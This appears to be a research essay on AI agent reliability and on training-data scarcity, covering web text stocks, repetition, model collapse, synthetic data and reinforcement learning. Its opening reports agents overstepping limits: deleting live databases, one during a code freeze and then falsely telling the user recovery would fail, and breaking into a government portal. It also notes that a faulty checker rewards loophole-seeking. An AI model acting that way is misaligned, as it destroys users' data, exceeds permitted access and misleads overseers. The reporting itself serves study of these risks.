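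In July 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for a test one and destroyed it. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that backups restored only part of the data. Wiping a test database is routine, so the action would have been harmless if the agent had been right.

In the best-known case of overstepping, in July 2025, software investor Jason Lemkin was building a product with Replit's agent and had ordered a freeze on all changes. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent deleted a live company database anyway. It then falsely told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work. Lemkin recovered the data manually, according to Fortune (2025), so the lasting harm was much smaller than it first appeared. But a user who believed the agent might have given up on the data.

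In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's researchers had asked it to look into medical spending. According to documents tabled in parliament and described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, then entered the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI's review found no evidence that it had reached patient records or personal information, or deleted anything.

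The breach of the Medicare portal happened on 19 June. OpenAI had documented it internally by 12 August, nearly eight weeks later, and emailed the Australian authorities on 10 September. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "unacceptable", criticised the delay and ordered an urgent review. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so the case is weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would do this. But it shows that even a leading developer could take weeks to notice. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes further cases that also took months to come to light, including two that OpenAI rated "critical".

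Few such incidents come with a count of how many runs went well. An exception is a UK AI Security Institute test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off, so this rate doesn't apply to office work.

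Collections of incidents show what kinds of harm occur, but they don't give a rate either. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention, and 25 of them involved both overreach and deception. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 unverified user reports. An AI classifier rated 79% of them negligible or minor and 3.4% severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. People are more likely to post about an agent that wrecked something than about one that made a small mistake, so the true share of severe cases may be lower.

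Better models should make fewer factual mistakes, but they may not overstep less often, since a more capable agent is also better at getting past obstacles. Overstepping is also harder to detect from the finished work. The Medicare agent could have written an accurate report on medical spending, and a reviewer who checked every figure would have found nothing wrong. Catching that kind of failure requires checking the agent's actions.

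The check also has to come before the action. In April 2026, an AI agent erased three months of customer data at the company PocketOS in nine seconds, according to Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*. A person watching the screen would hardly have had time to react.

Limits on access work as fast as the agent does. An agent that can't reach a live database can't delete it, whether by mistake or by overstepping. After its agent deleted Lemkin's database, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones and improve its tools for restoring data. A company can protect its own systems this way fairly cheaply. Protecting other people's systems is harder, because an agent that researches public spending, for example, needs the open internet.

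## Is human-written training text running out?

Even if current systems make too many errors to work alone, later ones may not, so the sceptical argument also depends on progress slowing. Sceptics expect it to slow partly because of a shortage of text. Any number of models can learn from the same page, so text "runs out" only when a single training run already includes everything worth learning from and the next model can't have a larger set. The training sets that developers have disclosed haven't reached that point, but they are closer to it than the usual comparison suggests.

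### How much text exists

The best-known estimate is from Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), which starts with the indexed web, the pages that search engines list. The researchers searched Google for 100 words whose frequency in web text they knew and noted the number of results for each. If a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index holds about 250 billion pages, which was their median estimate. Common Crawl, a free archive that many developers start from, has about 75 billion pages.

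"Will we run out of data?" estimates that Common Crawl contains 130 trillion tokens, the indexed web 510 trillion, and the whole web, including what search engines can't reach, 3,100 trillion. It then lowers the figure for the indexed web to exclude spam, duplicates and other poor text, and raises it by a factor of two to five because a model can keep learning when trained on the same text several times. The result is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

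The 300 trillion tokens include repeats, so they contain only 60 to 150 trillion tokens of distinct text, which is between an eighth and three-tenths of the indexed web.

### From tokens to dates

To forecast when developers will use all of this, Villalobos and colleagues averaged two projections. One extends the past growth of training sets. The other starts from a forecast of training compute and assumes 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio from the Chinchilla work. With D tokens, the model then has D/20 parameters, and the rule that compute is 6 × parameters × tokens becomes

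**C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D²**

For 300 trillion tokens, the formula gives a model with 15 trillion parameters and a training run of 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch's published figure is higher, at 5 × 10²⁸, because it is for 2028, Epoch's median date for full use of the stock. Epoch expects the stock to have grown to around 400 trillion tokens by then, for which the formula gives 4.8 × 10²⁸. A third more text supports nearly twice the compute because compute rises with the square of the amount of text.

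Because the compute limit rises with the square of the stock, it is even more uncertain than the stock itself. If the true stock is 100 trillion tokens, a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP would use all of it, and if it is 1,000 trillion, the limit is a hundred times higher. That difference moves the date when the text runs out by only a few years. Vladimir Nesov calculates in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) that the compute of the largest training systems was on course to grow about 3.55 times a year between 2022 and 2026, and at that pace a hundredfold increase takes less than four years. Epoch's 80% interval for when the stock will be fully used runs from 2026 to 2032.

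Overtraining makes a model cheaper to run but makes the text run out sooner. A company that overtrains by a factor of k uses √k times as much text for the same training compute. The compute column below follows from this formula, and the dates are Epoch's.

| Overtraining | Tokens per parameter | Compute at which 300 trillion tokens run out | Full use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 2028 |
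| Fivefold | 100 | 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2027 |
| Hundredfold | 2,000 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2025 |

Villalobos and colleagues found that hundredfold overtraining could maximise profit if customers care enough about price. Meta came close to that level with the smallest version of Llama 3, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. But it overtrained the 70-billion-parameter version only about tenfold, and developers generally overtrain their largest models less because the extra training is so expensive. Villalobos and colleagues considered fivefold a reasonable guess. The date they projected for hundredfold overtraining has now passed, and no disclosed training set from 2025 in the figures below reached a fifth of 300 trillion tokens.

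### The forecast that missed

Epoch had previously forecast an earlier date. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), the first version of the same paper, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues estimated that the world had about 9 trillion words (11 trillion tokens) of high-quality text, and expected training sets to reach that size before 2026. Their summary for Epoch's website, *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), gives median dates in early and mid-2024, with both 90% intervals ending in 2025.

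This forecast was right about demand. In 2024, Llama 3 used 15 trillion training tokens, more than the whole stock Epoch had estimated two years earlier. But Epoch's estimate of the supply was far too low, so the text did not run out.

Two findings from 2023 account for most of the revision. In 2022, Epoch had assumed that good training text was roughly half scraped web pages and half scarce curated material such as books and scientific papers. Penedo and colleagues then showed that carefully filtered web text could train better models than curated collections, which raised Epoch's estimate about fivefold. Muennighoff and colleagues showed that a model could train on the same text several times with little loss, which added the factor of two to five. Multiplying the old figure of about 10 trillion tokens by both factors gives 100 to 250 trillion, most of the way to 300 trillion.

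In both cases, the usable stock grew because developers learned to use more of the text already on the web, and it could grow again in the same way. It could also shrink. One reader of Nesov's essay objected that Muennighoff's experiments used datasets of under a trillion tokens. A dataset forty times larger may already contain the same ideas in many different words, in which case a model would learn less from training on it again.

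The old date for running out of text was still being cited after the estimate behind it had been replaced. *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* (Quach, 2024) reported that headlines in April 2024 warned the largest models could run out of new text by the end of the year, while the study's leader expected no real crunch until at least the end of the decade. In August 2026, the Chinese technology outlet ifanr, in *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了*, still said that high-quality text could run out in 2026, before public text as a whole. But the 2024 estimate already excludes text that is too poor to use, so it has no separate, earlier date for high-quality text.

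Epoch also did not assume that running out of text would slow progress. In 2022, when its forecast was most pessimistic, its staff estimated in a poll that there was only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040.

### What makes text "high-quality"

In their 2022 estimate, Villalobos and colleagues counted text as high-quality if it came from a source where people had already filtered it, such as peer-reviewed journals, Wikipedia or forums where users vote on posts. They looked at three well-known training sets and found that about half of each was scraped from the web, with books making up 15–20%, scientific papers 10–20%, and code and news less than 10% each.

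Developers now define the quality of text mostly by how well a model trained on it performs. They remove duplicates and obvious junk with simple rules, then use a small model to score each remaining page, often by its resemblance to a trusted sample, and discard pages that score below a threshold. To choose the threshold, they train small models on versions of the data filtered at different thresholds and compare the models' test scores. Nesov cites an experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues in which a model trained twice on the half of a data set that most resembled Wikipedia did better than a model trained once on the whole set.

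How much text counts as high-quality depends on the threshold, and the best threshold depends on what the model is for and how much other text is available. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that two datasets with the same token count can differ greatly in diversity, redundancy and relevance to a task. The developers of Solar Open, a Korean and English model, had 19.7 trillion tokens for pretraining, but their hand-picked specialised finance, legal and medical text came to only 0.4 trillion, according to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026). A company that wants a model to do legal work could be short of useful text even while the web as a whole still has plenty.

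### How much developers use now

Several developers publish the size of their training sets. In the table below, the figures for Llama 4 Scout and Qwen 3 come from Nesov, and the figure for GLM-5 comes from SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. The rest come from the developers' own reports: the Solar Open report, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026).

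| Model | Date | Training tokens | Share of 300 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | spring 2025 | 40 trillion | 13% |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | spring 2025 | 36 trillion | 12% |
| Solar Open (Upstage) | January 2026 | 19.7 trillion | 7% |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | February 2026 | 28.5 trillion | 10% |
| Nemotron 3 Super (NVIDIA) | April 2026 | 25 trillion | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion | 11% |
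| Motif 3 | August 2026 | 12.5 trillion | 4% |

The last column makes the limit look further away than it is, because it compares these models' training data with a stock that counts repeats. If Qwen 3's 36 trillion tokens were all different, they would be 24% to 60% of the 60 to 150 trillion distinct tokens behind Epoch's estimate. Alibaba could then use good public text to expand its training set to only about 1.7 to 4 times its current size, and further growth would have to come from repetition or other material.

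The disclosed sets have also stopped growing. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues found that the largest sets were doubling about every 16 months. If that pace had continued from Llama 4 Scout's 40 trillion tokens, the largest set would have had about 75 trillion by mid-2026, more than twice as many as DeepSeek's.

This may be the first sign of the shortage, but the table has a serious gap. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally don't publish the sizes of their training sets, and they have more compute than most of the companies listed. For GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, Epoch had to infer the sizes, about 13 trillion tokens each, from estimates of training compute. Companies may also have found that reinforcement learning is a better use of extra compute than another 40 trillion tokens of web pages, and the token counts aren't enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

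Developers' token counts aren't fully comparable either. Motif 3's 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion if its developer had divided the text into tokens the way others do. About 70% of its text came from datasets that NVIDIA had released, so some developers are largely training on the same pages. A token count alone therefore reveals little about the training text, and *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, scores the mix of languages and the mix of subjects as separate items.

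Much of the text these models are trained on wasn't written by humans. Models generated 4.5 trillion of Solar Open's training tokens. The data released with *K2-Horizon* (2026), an open family of models, totals about 21.6 terabytes, and only 5.3 terabytes of that is web and question-answering text. The rest is mostly material for mathematics, code and reasoning, and models rewrote or generated a good deal of it. The human-written part of a typical training set may therefore have levelled off earlier than the total did.

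### Where text has already run out

Some languages already have a shortage of training text. *Arkios* (2026), a paper on an English and Nepali model, reports that all the usable public Nepali text the developers could find came to 4.18 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with about 200 million parameters. Chinchilla had 350 times as many parameters. The Arkios developers had to repeat the Nepali text and fill most of the 150 billion training tokens with other text, mainly English.

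Chinese is a milder case. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese accounts for just 1.3% of web content. At that share, the indexed web would hold fewer than 7 trillion raw tokens of Chinese, so Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-V4 must have learned mostly from other material. A model can apply much of what it learns in one language to another, but it can't learn from other languages the facts and turns of phrase that people record only in their own. Beijing plans to build national data sets by 2028.

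New writing does little to relieve the shortage. Epoch expects growth from 300 to 400 trillion tokens by 2028, which is only about 7% a year, and a growing share of new pages isn't written by humans. Jassem (2026), in *Creeping AI*, reports that one in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation. Some of the best sources are also producing less. ifanr reports that programmers asked more than 200,000 questions a month on the forum Stack Overflow at its peak, but fewer than 50,000 two years after ChatGPT appeared. The lost volume is trivial beside the whole web, but it matters more that future models will find fewer human answers about new software.

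### Why sparse models need more text

Epoch's forecast assumes dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models are sparse, which means they use only a small share of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters, or about 3%. Only these active parameters count towards training compute, so sparse models need less compute to train to a given quality.

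Nesov argues that they also need more text. He relies on a January 2025 paper that found the best ratio of tokens to active parameters to be about three times the dense ratio when one parameter in eight is active, and about six times when one in 32 is. For the dense ratio he uses 40, which Meta measured for its largest Llama 3 model, rather than Chinchilla's 20. If r is the ratio, the text a training run needs is

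**D = √(r × C / 6)**

The table applies this to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which Nesov projected for the largest models of 2026, and to 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, at which Epoch expects text to run out.

| Type of model | Tokens per active parameter | Text needed at 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Text needed at 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, Chinchilla's ratio | 20 | 115 trillion | 410 trillion |
| Dense, Llama 3's ratio | 40 | 160 trillion | 580 trillion |
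| One in 8 active | 120 | 280 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
| One in 32 active | 240 | 400 trillion | 1,400 trillion |

On the bottom row, a 2026 model would need more than Epoch's 300 trillion tokens, two years before Epoch's median date. Sparsity accounts for a factor of six in the twelvefold difference between Nesov's and Epoch's ratios, and the remaining factor of two comes from Meta's measurement on its own data.

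DeepSeek's figures support the direction of Nesov's argument. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on about 670 tokens per active parameter, well above even his 240. The training took roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. With that much compute, a dense model trained at Chinchilla's ratio would use under 6 trillion tokens, while DeepSeek used 33 trillion.

But developers do not have to meet the best ratio. A developer without enough text can make more parameters active and accept a less efficient model. Sparse designs became popular because they save compute, so a text shortage would first reduce that saving. The loss would come sooner than Epoch's dates imply, but it would be much less serious than a halt in progress.

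### Text that developers can't freely use

Some of the text in Epoch's estimate is off limits. Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away in a file called robots.txt. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that within a year, such requests had come to cover at least 5% of the text in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and at least 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the web, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new sites.

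Crawlers can ignore a robots.txt request, and blocking a site now doesn't remove copies that developers made earlier. The restrictions therefore affect new text most, especially text from the carefully maintained sites that developers most want.

American courts have so far treated how a company gets its text as seriously as how it uses it. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. He also ruled that Anthropic could buy printed books and scan them, but not keep a library of pirated copies. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Also in June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case but suggested that authors with better evidence of lost sales could often win. In February 2025, another judge had ruled against Ross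 Intelligence, which used a rival's legal summaries to build a competing search tool.

The Anthropic ruling gives companies a reason to buy printed books. AGI-Signal (2026), in *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, reports that AI companies are ordering between 1,000 and a million used books at a time. They must want well-edited text that isn't already online, because even the largest orders add little volume. Books in a sample that Epoch examined averaged about 140,000 tokens, so a million would add 0.14 trillion tokens, less than 0.05% of Epoch's estimate of the stock.

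Companies also pay to license text, and Fortune (2024) described them as racing to secure good sources. Google reportedly agreed that year to pay Reddit about $60 million annually. Epoch's rough estimate is that Reddit holds 600 billion tokens of text, so the price is about $100 a year per million tokens. At that rate, 300 trillion tokens would cost $30 billion a year. Licensing is therefore affordable for selected sources but a very expensive way to replace the open web.

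The largest untapped source of human-written text is private. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook and messaging apps such as WhatsApp each hold on the order of 1,000 trillion tokens. Training on people's messages would gravely violate their privacy, the writing is probably worse than ordinary web text, and competing companies own different parts of it. Epoch calculates that even if one developer could use all of it, this would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand grows so fast.

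## Can models keep improving without new human text?

In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues predicted that developers would get around a text shortage by using text more efficiently, generating synthetic data, and training on other material such as images. At the time, synthetic data had reliably helped only in narrow fields such as mathematics and coding. Their list left out reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which is now a standard stage in training coding agents.

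### Training on the same text again

The cheapest substitute for new text is training on the old text again. The model learns less from each additional pass because it has already learned some of what the text contains.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to measure how quickly the value falls. In one comparison, a model that went through 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size that went through 178 billion different tokens once. They summarised their results in a formula:

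**D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))**

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have had the same effect. R\* sets how slowly the value of repeated text decays, and its best-fit value was 15.4.

Suppose a developer has 100 trillion distinct tokens, which is within the range behind Epoch's estimate of the stock.

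| Passes | Tokens processed | Equivalent in fresh tokens | Value of the last pass, compared with the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 trillion | 100 trillion | 100% |
| 4 | 400 trillion | 373 trillion | 85% |
| 16 | 1,600 trillion | 1,058 trillion | 39% |
| 40 | 4,000 trillion | 1,517 trillion | 8% |
| No limit | No limit | 1,639 trillion | 0% |

According to the formula, a repeated text is worth at most about sixteen times its length in new text, and an extra pass never makes the model worse. In practice, a model eventually overfits: it memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. Muennighoff and colleagues excluded most of the runs where this happened when they fitted the formula, so the lower rows of the table overstate the benefit of repetition.

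In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared training runs on repeated text directly with runs on fresh text. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text, which agrees with the earlier work. But the average value of a repeated token fell to half that of a fresh one after four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. The 2023 formula predicts this drop after about 25 passes.

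Larger models also stop improving after fewer passes over a fixed text. Chai and Xiong found that the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) likewise reports that larger models overfit faster. This is a problem for a company that has used all the good text and wants to keep making its models bigger. However, DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 800 times as many parameters as the largest model in Chai and Xiong's experiment, so these results don't establish an exact limit for current models.

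### Getting more from a fixed text

Repeating text with the usual training settings is wasteful, because developers chose those settings for a single pass. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) looked for better settings using only 200 million tokens of web text, about 1,400 books' worth, with no limit on compute.

Two changes helped most. The first was a much stronger penalty on large parameter values, which discourages memorising. The best penalty was up to 30 times the usual one, and with it larger models kept improving where they had previously overfitted. The second was to train several models separately on the same text and average their predictions. An average of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as the standard method would with 3.75 times as much text. Extrapolating to unlimited models of unlimited size raises that figure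 to 5.17 times.

Running several models for every answer would be expensive. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues had a group of eight small models write text, then trained one small model on a mixture of that text and the original. That single model kept 83% of the group's advantage.

A fivefold saving in text would postpone a shortage by about two years and four months if model size and training text grow at the same rate. Kim and colleagues estimate that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year, so the demand for text would double every year. Their fitted curves suggest that the saving would persist with more text, but the researchers tested it only up to 1.6 billion tokens, and Qwen 3's training set was more than 20,000 times larger.

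Time may be a harder limit than compute. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, found that training repeatedly on the same text works best with small batches. A batch is the amount of text the program processes before each adjustment of the model's parameters. Small batches and a few other changes raised the number of useful passes over a billion tokens from 8 to 32 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. But the adjustments have to happen one after another, so extra chips can speed them up only so much. Min extrapolates that training a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 trillion distinct tokens this way would take more than 20 years. To finish sooner, a company would have to use larger batches and give up part of the gain.

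Diffusion language models might also learn more from repeated text. They learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a passage, while standard models learn to predict the next word. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that diffusion models do better than standard ones when text is scarce and compute is plentiful. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) traces most of the advantage to randomly hiding words during training, and finds that standard models can match it with similar techniques. If so, developers can get the benefit without switching to diffusion models.

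### Model collapse

Models can write any amount of new text, but training on it is risky. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose the rare parts of what people wrote, an effect they called model collapse.

Chance alone can make rare information disappear when each model trains only on the previous model's output. Suppose one document in a million mentions a certain rare disease, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a million documents for the next model to train on. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model can't learn about the disease, and neither can any model after it. After five generations, the chance that the disease has disappeared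 is about 73%. Real models also learn the frequencies imperfectly, which adds errors.

Shumailov and colleagues further trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles and had it write a replacement for the whole collection. They trained the next model on the replacement and repeated the process. Later models were worse at predicting the real articles and wrote some text that the first model would never have produced. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original articles, the damage was minor.

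Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers keep their old data. They trained series of small models on children's stories. The loss rose from one generation to the next when each model's stories replaced the previous training set, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to it. The larger training set doesn't fully explain the difference, because models still got worse when the replacement set grew at the same rate as the accumulated one.

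For simple linear models, they also proved that the damage has a limit. With replacement, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows forever. If the data accumulates, the error added by generation i shrinks in proportion to 1/i², and the sum

**1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …**

never exceeds about 1.64. The total error therefore stays below 1.64 times the error of the first generation.

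However, an image model in the same study still got slowly worse as its data accumulated. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in the language experiment, so it shows that keeping a fixed, good collection prevents collapse, even when models wrote that collection. Still, developers can keep their old web crawls and choose what to add, so experiments that replace the old data are a poor model of what developers do.

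### Does synthetic text help?

Synthetic text that doesn't cause collapse is harmless, but it may not improve a model. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) tested when it does by training more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters.

Researchers tested two kinds of synthetic training text. For one, a model rewrote existing web pages in clearer English or as questions and answers. For the other, a model wrote new textbook chapters on topics drawn from the web. When the training set was large, a mixture of one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds ordinary web text reached a given loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. Rewritten pages alone were no faster than web text, and textbooks alone were clearly worse. Training on textbook mixtures also produced some of the patterns that the theory of model collapse predicts.

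A leading developer would probably get a smaller speed-up than Kang and colleagues did. They compared their mixtures with unfiltered web text, and rewriting a messy page also cleans it. Developers who already filter their pages carefully would benefit less from that cleaning.

Rewriting a text can put the same fact in several forms, which seems to help a model learn it, but it can't supply a fact that is missing from both the text and the model rewriting it. In a clearer example of this benefit, Kim and colleagues mixed a small model's own output with its original training text and trained a second model of the same size and design on the mixture. The second model outperformed the first. Because the mixture contained no new information, the gain must have come from better use of the original text.

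It isn't clear whether larger models can use more synthetic text. Kang and colleagues found that a high share of it became slightly harmful as models grew. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports the opposite trend, with the best share rising from about 12.5% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 25% for one with 6 billion. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) also finds that larger models tolerate about twice as much. None of these experiments used a model with more than 12 billion parameters.

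Several developers besides Solar Open's have used synthetic text anyway. Trinity Large, an open model with 400 billion parameters, was trained on 17 trillion tokens of web and synthetic text (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, 2026). The developers of A.X K2 used stronger open models to write new training data and greatly increased the share of material that shows agents using tools (*A.X K2 Technical Report*, 2026). The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes synthetic code reviews, explanations and translations between programming languages, and finds that they usefully supplement human code, particularly for smaller models. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compares many ways of rewriting web pages and releases the best method's output as an open dataset of 486 billion tokens.

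*It's All Training* (2026) describes an entirely synthetic pretraining dataset generated from just 50,000 Wikipedia articles. A 600-million-parameter model could answer questions after pretraining on this dataset, while the same model pretrained on web data gave no valid answers until it was trained further.

But the models that write such a collection were trained on far more than 50,000 articles, and some of the information from that training passes into the text. Training on this kind of synthetic text is therefore an efficient way to bring a small model closer to an existing large one. Its success is weaker evidence that the best model could improve by training on its own output.

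### Learning from attempts

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks does not depend on a better teacher, because an automatic check decides which attempts were good. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) describes a complete training run. The researchers work at Surge AI, which sells expert-made training data, so they have an interest in showing that such data works. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 programming tasks, in cycles of four steps.

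1. The training program picked 16 tasks, and the model attempted each one eight times.
2. Hidden tests scored every attempt by the share of the requirements it met. An attempt that broke a feature of existing software scored zero.
3. The program compared each score with the average for the eight attempts at the same task.
4. It adjusted the model to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

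The strength of the adjustment depends on an attempt's advantage:

**advantage = (score − average score of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight**

People wrote only the tasks and the tests, so the method needs little human text. The model generated the rest of the training material in about 13,800 attempts (108 cycles of 128), each up to 262,144 tokens long, which takes a lot of compute.

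The tasks have to be of the right difficulty. If all eight attempts get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. With simple pass-or-fail scoring and a chance q of passing, this happens with probability

**q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸**

That is 43% for a task the model passes 10% of the time, and 66% for one it passes 5% of the time. Mehta and colleagues gave partial credit so that the program could still rank failed attempts. Partial credit doesn't help when a task has become too easy. A model that always succeeds at a task has nothing more to learn from it, so a developer needs a steady supply of harder tasks.

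### What the tasks cost

Each task needs an instruction, a working software environment and a checking program, and all three must agree. *UI-Mate* (2026), a report on agents that operate ordinary computer programs, calls writing such tasks by hand expensive and describes a way to automate it. Its developers require every checker to return 0 before the agent has done anything and 1 for a correctly finished example. They separately test whether the checker captures what the instruction asked for, since a checker could get both cases right and still accept bad work. A faulty checker is particularly harmful in training because it rewards the model for every loophole it finds, and the model learns to look for more.

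Automation matters because building tasks by hand is expensive. Suppose an expert needs two days to build a task and earns $1,000 a day. The 1,700 tasks would cost about $3.4 million, which a large developer could afford, but a million tasks would cost about $2 billion. Villalobos and colleagues noted in 2024 that leading laboratories spent far more on compute than on data, and expected the balance to reverse if data became the bottleneck. Developers could spend more on experts, but hand-made tasks can't become as plentiful as web pages were.

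### New ability, or better use of old ability?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only helps it use abilities from pretraining more reliably. They often test this by letting the model from before this training try each problem many times. If it occasionally finds the solution, reinforcement learning has only made it succeed more often.

Much of the evidence supports this deflationary view. Mehta and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, who argued that much of the gain from reinforcement learning on reasoning problems comes from favouring solutions the original model could already produce. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites findings that models already check their work and backtrack before any reinforcement learning. It also describes an experiment where starting the answer with a short cue, such as "Alright" for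 the model Qwen3, recovered much of the gain. Since a one-word cue can't teach a model mathematics, the model must already have had the ability behind that part of the gain.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) takes the other side, arguing that training on simple steps lets a model build long solutions that it could not produce before. If a problem takes ten steps and the original model gets each one right half the time, it will solve the problem once in 1,024 attempts on average. If training raises its success on each step to 90%, it will solve the problem about 35% of the time. A researcher who gave the original model 100 attempts would probably see no success and call the ability new, although the model could already do each step half the time.

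So the two sides may partly be describing the same change. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, found that a small model trained on mathematics solved more competition problems than it had before that training, at every number of attempts up to 32. The training therefore did more than make the first attempt as good as the best of 32. With thousands of attempts, the model without that training might still have caught up.

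The dispute matters more to forecasters than to buyers, who benefit either way. If the training can only reward what a model already does sometimes, it will stall on problems where no attempt earns a reward. Developers can extend that limit by giving partial credit and making tasks steadily harder, but they still depend on pretraining for a starting point.

Mehta and colleagues' results suggest that a model can improve a lot even if training only helps it make better use of abilities it already has. On one benchmark, the original model's typical failed attempt still passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. The model had usually missed a requirement, tested too little, broken something else or relied on an unchecked assumption. Small, silent errors like these make an agent unsafe to leave unsupervised, and the trained model avoided them on the tasks that only it solved.

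### Images, video, code and records of use

Images and video are another possible source of training data. Villalobos and colleagues assume that an image, or one second of video, is worth about 30 tokens of text. An hour of video is then worth 108,000 tokens, somewhat less than an average book, and it would take 2.8 billion hours to match their estimate of 300 trillion tokens of text. This conversion measures only the quantity of data. A thousand hours of traffic footage may teach a model a lot about cars but nothing about contracts. They also note that scientific data, such as astronomical measurements, had not proved useful for training language models.

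Adding computer code has worked better. Muennighoff and colleagues found that when English text was scarce, adding Python code could help as much as doubling the text, even on tests that involved no programming. But leading developers already train on large amounts of code, so they have presumably gained most of this benefit.

Records of how people use AI may be more valuable for office work. When an employee rewrites an agent's draft, the changes show what the employer wanted, which web pages seldom do. Shumailov and colleagues expect data on genuine human interactions to become more valuable as model-written text fills the web. However, these records are often confidential, and any mistake the employee misses looks like good work in the record.

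### Do gains on checkable tasks carry over?

Much office work can't be checked automatically, so the value of reinforcement learning there depends on transfer, the degree to which training on one kind of task improves performance on another.

Within programming, the gains transfer well. Mehta and colleagues tested their model on six benchmarks that shared no tasks with its training.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
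|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | 5.0% | 25.0% |

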